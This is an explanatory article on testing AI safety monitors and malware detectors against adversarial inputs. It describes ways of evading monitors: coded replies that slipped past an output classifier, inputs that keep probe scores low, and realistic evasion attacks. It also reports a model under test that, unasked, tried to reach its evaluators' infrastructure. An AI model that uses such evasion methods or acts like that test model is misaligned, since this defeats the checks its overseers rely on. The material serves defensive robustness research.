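# Realistic constraints on adversarial inputs when testing the robustness of AI monitors

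## What does an AI monitor decide, and what is an adversarial input to it?

An AI monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop people who try hard to get around the refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding monitors to Google's Gemini models. Monitors are also useful for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by running code, browsing and using other tools, because a monitor can block an agent's action before it causes harm. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

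For each message, exchange or action, the monitor returns a flag or no flag. The people who run the system decide what happens next. A flag may trigger an automated safeguard or a human review, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, or it may only send the case to a slower, more careful monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a chain for the company's internal traffic, with probes first, then a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and finally people.

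### Three kinds of monitor

A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models trained further on synthetic data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version of the system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer without the prompt. Attackers got past the second classifier by having the model reply in coded language, which can look harmless without the prompt. Anthropic then switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always with the prompt as context.

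A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that has been told what to look for, so it needs no special training. Kramár and colleagues append the text under review to fixed instructions, send both to a Gemini model and take the verdict from its reply. The method extends easily to agents, where the monitor may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes on the way to an answer or action), or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought outperformed monitoring actions alone in practical settings.

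A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Because the guarded model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate language model. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and running it requires access to that model's internals.

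Whether a probe or a language model that reads the text catches more harm depends on the task and on how much training went into the monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, their company Reflection AI's language model, on more than a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in transcripts held out from training, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. Kramár and colleagues found a much smaller difference on cyberattack requests to Gemini. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, slightly worse than the 2.04% of their best prompted model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

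Developers often combine these kinds of monitor. In Anthropic's production system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a trained classifier. The final score for that traffic combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Passing on so little traffic saves a lot of computation, but an input that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

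Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the monitor flags a case. Write $s(x)$ for the score of an input $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The monitor flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$. A missed detection is a harmful case that scores at or below $\tau$, and a false positive is a harmless case that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags:

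$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = P\big(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ harmless}\big).$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the added false flags soon outnumber the added catches. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million harmless conversations yield 1,000 false flags. If the same traffic also contains 100 harmful conversations and the monitor catches 90 of them, about one flag in twelve is correct. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch five more, and the false positive rate rises to 1%, the monitor raises 10,000 false flags and 95 correct ones. A service that refuses on every flag would annoy many customers to catch those five, and a team that reviews flags by hand would need many more reviewers.

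Published systems therefore prioritise a low false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the classifiers they compare so that each refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their production system refused 0.05% of live queries in a month-long trial. This figure is a flag rate rather than a false positive rate, since some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

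A false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers picked. A student asking how a famous data breach happened sounds much more like an attacker than someone asking for help with a spreadsheet. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure these two kinds of harmless request separately, and do the same for several kinds of attack. The table gives some of their results for two prompted models and two probes. The known jailbreaks are publicly available prompting methods for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that a language model rewrote to look natural.

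| Monitor | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary very long requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
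| Probe that keeps only peak scores | 1.88% | 43.97% | 17.45% | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% |

The probe in the bottom row is unusable because it flags nearly half of all very long ordinary requests, even though the last two columns alone make it look by far the most robust. A robustness figure means little without the false positive rate at which testers obtained it, and they need to measure that rate on traffic like what the monitor will face.

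Lowering the threshold sometimes helps very little. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a prompted monitor on transcripts of models with hidden objectives, using tasks chosen to make those objectives hard to spot. On the only task where the monitor caught anything, lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 cut the share of missed cases from 100% to 95% for one model and from 95% to 73% for another. The monitor gave most of the harmful transcripts low scores, as if they were harmless, and no choice of $\tau$ fixes that.

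### Adversarial inputs and how testers count them

An adversarial input is one that somebody has written or altered on purpose to make a model misjudge it, unlike an ordinary input that a monitor happens to get wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where the usual method is to add a small change $\delta$, often too small for a person to notice, to an image $x$ so that the classifier gives the wrong answer for $x + \delta$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) counts the altered image as adversarial even if the classifier still gets it right. Text does not allow an invisible $\delta$ in quite the same way, because changing even one word is visible, and an attacker may prefer to write the whole message from scratch. Someone attacking an AI monitor usually wants a missed detection, meaning that a harmful input, output or action scores below the threshold.

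Testers summarise the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. These two rates can be very different. Alfano and colleagues ran an automated attacker against Beam on 100 harmful objectives. The attacker succeeded on half of them with 30 queries per objective, and on 84% with 256 queries. An objective counts as a success if a single query works, so the rate per objective could be 84% even if most queries failed.

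Testers also have to define a successful attack. Anthropic's testers use a judge, a language model that compares each answer with a list of criteria, and they count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. Kramár and colleagues use "success rate" more loosely, to mean the share of jailbreak prompts that a monitor fails to flag. This measures the monitor's errors, but the guarded model might still have refused some of the unflagged prompts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam with their probe switched on, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, and the attackers had no chance to adjust to the probe.

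What an attack can achieve depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and can calculate which changes to an input would lower the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes as either a label or a set of probabilities. Probabilities are more useful to the attacker because they show whether a change helped slightly, even when the label stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* adds a harder case in which the attacker cannot query the model at all and must prepare inputs that fool most models of the same general type.

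Someone attacking a commercial monitor usually has close to black-box access, and may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the monitor or from the model it monitors. Developers who test their own monitors can give themselves any level of access.

### Who the adversary might be

The user is the adversary in most published tests. Users write the prompts, see the answers, and can try again until they give up or the provider bans them. They are trying to get help that the system should refuse.

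A third party can also attack without talking to the agent directly. An agent that summarises web pages or sorts email reads text written by strangers, and a stranger can plant instructions in it. The user is then a victim of the attack. The third party controls only one of the documents the agent reads, and often sees no reply. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, separately from direct prompting attacks.

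The remaining candidate for the attacker is the monitored model itself. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. Without being asked, the model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The institute also built a monitor to count such cheating and reworked it several times to reduce false positives. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Unlike a human attacker, the model produces the material that the monitor reads, including both its actions and its reasoning text. Whether it can shape that material to get past a particular monitor depends on its abilities and on what it has learned about the monitor.

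These adversaries have different powers, and a test can easily give an attacker more power than any of them has. The automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built to generate training data could send user messages, replace the results that tools returned to the agent, rewrite the developer's instructions and rewind the conversation to an earlier point. A developer who rents access to a model may have most of those options. A customer of a finished chat product has fewer, and a stranger with a web page can at best influence one tool result. In a white-box test, a researcher who has a probe's parameters can calculate exactly which change to the activations would bring the score below the threshold, but users can only send words, and there may be no words that produce that change. An attack on a classifier is a threat only if someone can carry it out and gain by it, and an attacker gains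 nothing from an input that produces a worthless answer. Which attacks, then, should count in a test of a monitor?

Malware researchers encountered this problem early because their detectors faced real adversaries from the start, and because a disguised malicious program still has to run. A researcher could easily fool a detector by changing the numbers it computed from a file, without knowing whether any working file would produce those numbers.

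## How did malware research separate changes to features from changes to working files?

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes how attacks that change the numerical features a detector uses relate to attacks with working files. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years. Only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those changed only the features. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) credit them with the first general mathematical account of attacks on real objects.

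### From a file to numbers and back

Call the set of real objects the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ and the set of possible number lists the feature space $\mathcal{X}$. A feature mapping is a function

$$\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$$

that turns an object $z$ into a vector of $n$ numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$. DREBIN, the Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, has a simple one. It goes through a long list of things an app may contain, such as requests for permissions and web addresses in the code, and records a 1 for each item it finds and a 0 for each item it does not.

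Computing the feature vector $\varphi(z)$ from a file is routine, but constructing a file from a vector is much harder. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. One difficulty is that many files share the same vector. For example, DREBIN records that an app requests access to the contacts list, but not what the app does with the contacts. The other difficulty is that some vectors match no working file. If an app has to import a library before it can call a certain function, a vector that includes the call without the import matches no working app.

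Neural networks that classify images are easier to attack than malware detectors. Their mappings are not invertible either, but they are differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how the score responds to a small change in each pixel and change the pixels accordingly. An app either requests a permission or does not, so an attacker cannot change that feature by a small amount. Someone attacking a malware detector therefore has to search, either by trying changes to the file and keeping those that help, or by using a rough inverse of the mapping to guess which changes will move the features in the right direction.

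The definition also includes features that a neural network computes internally, so it covers a probe that reads a language model's activations as well as a checklist of permissions.

### Attacking the numbers

Let $s(x)$ again be the detector's score, now with the threshold at 0. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, with one entry per feature, that brings the score below 0. Some changes make no sense for the kind of object in question. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255, and a researcher who studies programs may decide that features can appear but not disappear, since removing part of a program could break it. Pierazzi and colleagues write $\Omega$ for the set of such limits and $\delta \models \Omega$ for a change that respects them. For a detector with two classes, the attack is to find

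$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \,\models\, \Omega} s(x + \delta),$$

and it succeeds if $s(x + \delta^*) < 0$.

In image research, $\Omega$ usually includes a cap on the total size of $\delta$, because a small change leaves the picture looking the same. Such a cap is harder to justify for software. Grosse and colleagues (2017) limited an earlier attack on Android malware detectors to 20 changed features, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20, because an app can gain far more features without behaving differently.

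### Four constraints on a real file

In a problem-space attack, the attacker applies a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ to a file $z$ to obtain a new file $\mathbf{T}(z)$. Pierazzi and colleagues require the new file to satisfy four constraints, $\Gamma = \{\mathcal{T}, \Upsilon, \Pi, \Lambda\}$, which earlier papers had mentioned but never collected.

The available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$, are the changes the attacker can make. Xu and colleagues (2016) attacked detectors of malicious PDFs by both adding and removing document elements. Pierazzi and colleagues only added material to Android apps, to avoid damaging the malicious part. These choices define different attackers, so a detector that withstands every possible addition may still fail against someone who can also rewrite or remove code.

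Preserved semantics means that the altered file still does what the attacker wanted from the original. Computer scientists have shown that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave in the same way, so the definition relies on a suite of automated tests, $\Upsilon$. Each test $t$ compares the two files in some respect and returns 1 if they match, and the constraint is that

$$t(z, \mathbf{T}(z)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t \in \Upsilon.$$

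In the keynote slides *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, Cavallaro (2023), one of the paper's co-authors, suggests testing whether malware crashes, whether it still contacts the attacker's server, and whether it still encrypts the user's home folder. A program can easily pass the crash test and fail the other two. Ling and colleagues draw a similar distinction for Windows malware, where the altered file must keep a valid format, still run, and do the same harm. Xu and colleagues ran their altered PDFs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to confirm that the malicious network activity remained. A claim that an attack preserved a file's function is only as strong as the tests in $\Upsilon$, because preservation is always relative to those tests.

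Some published attacks have failed to meet this constraint. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an Android attack by Yang and colleagues (2017) broke most of the apps it modified, on average after ten or more modifications. Evading a hardened detector takes more than 50 modifications.

An altered file is plausible if a person who inspects it takes it for an ordinary one. The set $\Pi$ contains the checks for this, which are usually manual. In preliminary experiments, the altered Android apps tended to request too many permissions, which might have made an analyst suspicious, so the researchers limited how many permissions could be added to an app. Plausibility is more subjective than function, and researchers have often measured it with user studies. Quiring and colleagues (2019), who disguised the authorship of source code, surveyed developers on whether the result looked human-written.

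Robustness to preprocessing concerns the cleaning and filtering that defenders can do without machine learning. Grosse and colleagues disguised malware by adding entries to the app's manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. A simple program can remove this disguise by finding and deleting permissions that the app never uses. Formally, $A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ must hold for every step $A$ in a set of preprocessing steps $\Lambda$, so no step changes the altered file. This condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because a step could change the file and still leave its score low.

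Attacks that fail this constraint often exploit features that the classifier should not have relied on. Xu and colleagues attacked PDF detectors and found that the presence of font objects had been critical to the classification, although fonts have little to do with whether a document is malicious. An attacker can easily change a feature like that, but a defender can filter it out just as easily, and it is one of the first things developers remove when they improve the detector.

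The constraints in $\Gamma$ together determine which feature changes are possible, so $\Omega$ follows from $\Gamma$. However, $\Gamma$ is usually stricter than $\Omega$, because some requirements on real files are not reflected in the feature values. For instance, an attacker may want to keep an app about as large as ordinary apps, even if the detector's features do not record size. The constraints must also be interpreted differently for a text message, because it has no code to run.

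### Side-effect features

Changing one thing in a real file often forces other changes. To add a function call that is typical of harmless apps, an attacker also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the function depends on, and the detector may register these extras as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a vector $\eta$. If the attacker wanted the change $\delta^*$, the real file has the features

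$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

The attacker chose $\delta^*$ to lower the score, but the side effects come from keeping the file valid and can push the score in either direction. In software, the attacker generally can't feasibly compute their exact effect in advance, partly because the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Changes to a digital image have no side effects because the attacker can set each pixel separately.

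The full problem-space attack is to find

$$\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} \; s\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma.$$

Going from feature changes to a working file can be thought of as a projection. The attacker finds the best vector that $\Omega$ allows and, if no real file has those features, moves to a vector that some real file does have. This move can't improve on the best vector, so the strongest attack with a real file is at most as strong as the strongest attack on feature values alone. If the original vector only just crosses the threshold, the side effects of making a working file may push the score back to the wrong side. Aiming for a much lower score leaves some room for those side effects.

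### One classifier under three rules

An invented detector with five features shows how much depends on the rules. Each of $A$ to $E$ is 1 if the file has the feature and 0 if it does not, and the score is

$$s = 4A + B - 2C - 2D + 1.5E - 2.$$

As before, a score above 0 means malicious. The sample is a malicious file with $A = B = 1$ and none of the other features, so it scores $4 + 1 - 2 = 3$. How many features must an attacker change to get it past the detector?

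If the attacker may change any feature, deleting $A$ is enough to pass the detector, because it lowers the score by 4 points to −1. But the file needs $A$ to work, so the changed file does nothing.

A more careful researcher allows features to be added but not removed. Adding either $C$ or $D$ alone lowers the score to 1, which is not enough. Adding both lowers it to $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$. The attack now needs two changes, and the file keeps $A$.

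Now suppose that in real files $D$ never appears without $E$, perhaps because the code that produces $D$ depends on a component that the detector records as $E$. An attacker who adds $C$ and $D$ then also adds $E$, so the score is $3 - 2 - 2 + 1.5 = 0.5$ and the detector still catches the file. The other options fail too, since $C$ alone gives 1, $D$ with $E$ gives 2.5, and $E$ alone raises the score.

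| Rule | Smallest successful attack | Best score with that attack, or overall if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature may change | Delete $A$ (one change, but the file no longer works) | −1 |
| Features may only appear | Add $C$ and $D$ (two changes) | −1 |
| Real files, additions only | None | 0.5 |

In the notation above, with the features in alphabetical order, the additions-only rule is a choice of $\Omega$, the attack under it is $\delta^* = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the side effect is $\eta = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$. The classifier is the same in every row, but one tester would report that a single change defeats it, another that two changes do, and a third that no real attack exists.

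The last verdict, that no real attack exists, is the easiest to get wrong, because the tester has to be sure of having considered every change an attacker could make. Suppose the file does not need $B$ and the attacker can remove it. Adding $C$ and $D$, with their side effect $E$, and removing $B$ brings the score to $4 - 2 - 2 + 1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, and the file gets through. If $E$ instead has a weight of 0.5, the two additions and their side effect give −0.5 without any deletion.

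### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when an attack on the numbers corresponds to a real one. The first is that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists:

$$\exists\, \mathbf{T}: \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\; s\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big) < 0 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \exists\, \delta \models \Omega: s(x + \delta) < 0.$$

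For the proof, let $\delta$ be the difference between the features of any real file that evades the detector and those of the original. This $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$ because $\Gamma$ is at least as strict, and it brings the score below 0, so it is a successful feature-space attack.

This helps a defender because if no permitted change to the numbers evades the detector, no real file does either, and changing numbers is much faster than building and testing files. But the guarantee holds only if $\Omega$ permits every feature change that a real attacker could cause. It fails if $\Omega$ caps changes at 20 features when attackers can add 50, or allows only additions when they can remove $B$. The search also has to be exhaustive. Finding the lowest possible score is easy for a linear detector like the invented one, but with a deep neural network a search can fail even though an attack exists.

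The converse of the theorem is false. In the invented example, adding $C$ and $D$ succeeds as a feature-space attack under the additions-only rule, but no real file implements it.

The second theorem gives a condition under which a feature-space attack is enough. A real attack exists if some $\delta \models \Omega$ brings the score below 0 and, in addition, the attacker can produce every permitted feature vector as a valid file:

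$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists\, \mathbf{T}: \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\; \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta.$$

In other words, the attacker can set the features at will. Someone who edits the pixels of a digital image can nearly do this. The attacker in the invented example cannot, because no transformation adds $D$ without $E$. An attacker who can set only some features freely can restrict the search to those. In the example, $C$ is one of them, but adding $C$ alone leaves the score at 1.

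Full control over the features is sufficient for an attack but not necessary, because an attacker needs only one file that works. With the lower weight on $E$, such a file exists even though adding $D$ also adds $E$. For most malware detectors, a feature-space attack exists but the attacker cannot set features at will. The theorems do not settle whether a working file exists in such cases, so somebody has to try to build one.

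### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues separated changes to features from changes to working files in experiments on 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They labeled the apps with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus products on a file. An app counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did. They discarded the rest. They trained on a random two thirds of the remaining apps and tested on the other third. A split by date would have been closer to real use, but then they could not have told whether a classifier failed because of the attack or because malware had changed over time.

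They attacked two classifiers. DREBIN adds up a learned weight for each feature in the app. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that prevents any single weight from becoming very large, so an attacker has to change more features to get past it. This protection also makes Sec-SVM detect less malware when nobody is attacking. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69%.

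The researchers started from these correctly detected apps and assumed an attacker with white-box access. The attack only added material to an app, and they designed the additions not to change what the app does when it runs. In one version they stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold, and in the other they continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps.

| Classifier | Target score | Detected malicious apps | Altered without tool errors | Evasion among those |
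|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Well inside the benign range | 5,330 | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Well inside the benign range | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers conclude that criminals could offer a service that disguises malware.

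Sec-SVM's designers had measured robustness by the number of features an attacker must change, and by that measure it did better than DREBIN, as intended. But having to change more features did little to hinder attackers. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN in size and similar statistics, and most of both fell within the normal range for benign apps. Counting changed features had therefore overestimated the robustness of the defence. Testing only in feature space can also underestimate robustness, as in the invented example, where the test found an attack although no real one existed.

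### What the experiment leaves unproved

The 100% figure excludes every app on which the editing software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a research tool, not to a theoretical obstacle. They may well be right, and better software could presumably handle many of these apps. But for the stronger attack on Sec-SVM, the exclusion removes about 1,100 apps, more than a quarter of the sample, and there is no evidence on whether versions of those apps exist that both work and evade detection. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 73.3%.

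The excluded apps are probably not a random sample. The tool failed more often when the attack aimed for a lower score, and more often against Sec-SVM, which takes more changes to evade. Apps that need a lot of editing may therefore be overrepresented among those excluded. The exclusions also affect the comparison between the classifiers. Both have a 100% evasion rate when the excluded apps are left out, but when tool failures are counted, the simpler attack produced an evasive app for 89.5% of the malware that DREBIN detected and 80.4% of the malware that Sec-SVM detected. That difference would matter little to a criminal with thousands of malicious apps, but it might matter to one who needed to disguise a particular app.

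To check that the altered apps still worked, the researchers installed and ran each one on an emulator, software that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test. It can reveal that an app's structure has broken, but it does not explore everything the app can do. An app that starts normally might no longer steal messages or contact its server. The argument that the malicious behaviour survived therefore depends mainly on the design of the attack. That argument is reasonable, since additions that never affect a running app should leave the rest of it alone, but it assumes that the editing tool worked exactly as intended, and this tool had known bugs. Under the paper's definition, whether semantics are preserved depends on the test suite, and the emulator run covers only the first of the questions on Cavallaro's slides, whether the program crashes. *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android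 OS (2022)*, a survey of this kind of attack, uses the way researchers check that altered apps still function as one of the main criteria for classifying their work.

The evidence for plausibility is similar. The researchers argued from the design of the attack and compared app statistics, which they call a qualitative analysis, but did not ask malware analysts to look at the apps. The experiment also covers only detectors that examine an app without running it. Because the attack preserves the app's malicious behaviour, a detector that monitors the app as it runs would detect that behaviour.

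The extended journal version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), uses about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again finds that evading both the standard classifier and its hardened version is feasible. It also replaces robustness to preprocessing with a constraint called absent artifacts. The new name fits an objection that the original paper raised against a Windows attack by Rosenberg and colleagues (2018), which left traces that simple rules could detect. Such traces can reveal an altered file even if no preprocessing step removes them.

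The other addition is a study of hardening, which means training classifiers on adversarial inputs to make them more robust. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, had called the effects of such training on malware classifiers under-explored. In the Android experiment, choosing the feature changes took almost no time, and nearly all the work went into editing the apps. Hardening would therefore be much faster if altered feature vectors worked as well as altered apps.

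## Does robustness to unrealistic attacks carry over to realistic ones?

Hardening a classifier takes many adversarial inputs, because developers have to attack it again after each round of training. Unrealistic attacks, which change the classifier's inputs without regard to whether anyone could produce the result, generate these much faster than realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that realistic attacks took 3.8 to 4.7 times as long on text classifiers and 7.9 times as long on a detector of malicious network traffic. For Windows malware, an attack on the features took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that produced working files took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, generating 100,000 examples would take about three minutes with the feature attack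 and more than seven weeks with the realistic one.

Realistic attacks take expertise to design, and running malware requires an isolated machine. Developers would save a lot of work if a classifier that resists unrealistic attacks also resisted realistic ones.

### Malicious PDFs

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this on four detectors of malicious PDFs. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, rely on a document's structure, and each feature records whether the file's tree of objects contains a particular path. SL2013 has 6,087 features, and Hidost, which merges similar paths, has 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which relies on metadata and content, such as file size and counts of certain keywords. One version uses the values of 135 measurements, and the other records only whether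 each is zero.

The realistic attack was EvadeML, the system that Xu and colleagues built to add and remove PDF elements. It generates variants of a file, checks in a sandbox that they still misbehave, and develops the most promising ones further for up to 20 generations. The unrealistic attack looks for a feature vector $x$ that minimises

$$s(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M \rVert^2,$$

where $x_M$ holds the features of the original malicious file and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. The search adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time, and nothing in it checks whether a PDF with the features $x$ could exist.

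To harden a detector, the researchers attacked it, added the successful evasions to the training data as malicious examples, retrained it and repeated the process. They stopped when the attack found nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. Then they ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives the share of these files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

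| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on feature changes | Hardened on feature changes, conserved features fixed | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, real-valued (content) | 2% | 100% | Not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary (content) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Hardening on feature changes helped the structure-based detectors a good deal, but EvadeML still got 38 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost, compared with four and two after hardening on EvadeML itself. For the real-valued PDFRate, hardening on feature changes worked even better than hardening on EvadeML. This is the only content-based detector that provides evidence about hardening, because the binary version of PDFRate resisted EvadeML from the start.

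Tong and colleagues do not establish why structure and content differ. Their next experiment does show part of what went wrong with structure. They define a conserved feature as one that the attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. An algorithm found eight of these in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the binary PDFRate. The unrealistic attack had been free to delete them. The researchers therefore added the constraint

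$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every } i \in S,$$

where $S$ is the set of conserved features, and hardened the detectors again. Robustness rose to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost. SL2013 and the binary PDFRate also did better on ordinary files than after hardening without the constraint. Presumably the unconstrained attack had filled the training data with vectors that no malicious file could have, all labelled malicious. Such examples push a detector towards flagging harmless files and do little to prepare it for real attacks.

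Conserved features are hard to guess. The researchers used a standard statistical method to pick the eight most useful features of SL2013, and only three were conserved. An expert would probably think of JavaScript first, since most malicious PDFs use it. Fixing only the features that involve JavaScript made SL2013 100% robust but left Hidost at 53%, worse than with no constraint.

Five more attacks reversed the ranking in the table. Detectors hardened on EvadeML did badly against most of them. MalGAN, which only adds features, got past most of these detectors every time, but it never got past a detector hardened with conserved features. Another attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction. It cut the robustness of the real-valued version hardened on EvadeML to 30%, while the version hardened on feature changes stayed at 100%.

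A likely reason is that EvadeML had supplied evasions of only 40 files, all from one search procedure, whereas the feature-space attack could change almost anything. The MalGAN result deserves less weight than the others because the researchers ran MalGAN on feature vectors and never built the PDFs. An attack that hides a malicious script inside a harmless file also exposed a weakness that training may not be able to fix, because the attack can place the script on a path that SL2013 and Hidost do not record.

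### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues repeated the comparison in three domains. In each, they hardened one copy of a classifier against an unrealistic attack that takes little compute and another copy against a realistic attack. They then measured each copy's robust accuracy, the share of realistic adversarial inputs it classified correctly.

For text, the researchers used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. They gave it one round of ordinary training, then four rounds on adversarial examples. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells important words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. To detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, they trained a neural network on three sets of traffic records. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a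 standard method from image research that follows the gradient of the classifier's error. The realistic attack, FENCE, also uses gradients but keeps related features consistent, so that a change in the number of packets comes with a change in the number of bytes. For Windows malware, they retrained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on 1,500 adversarial examples from each attack. The realistic attack was AIMED, which alters program files and checks in a sandbox that the altered programs still work.

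| Data | Realistic attack | Not hardened | Hardened on cheap attack | Hardened on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
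| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic examples fully protected botnet detectors against realistic attacks, but it gave text classifiers only some protection and Windows malware detectors practically none. Using four times as many misspelled examples never made the text classifiers as robust as training on TextFooler examples had, and raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

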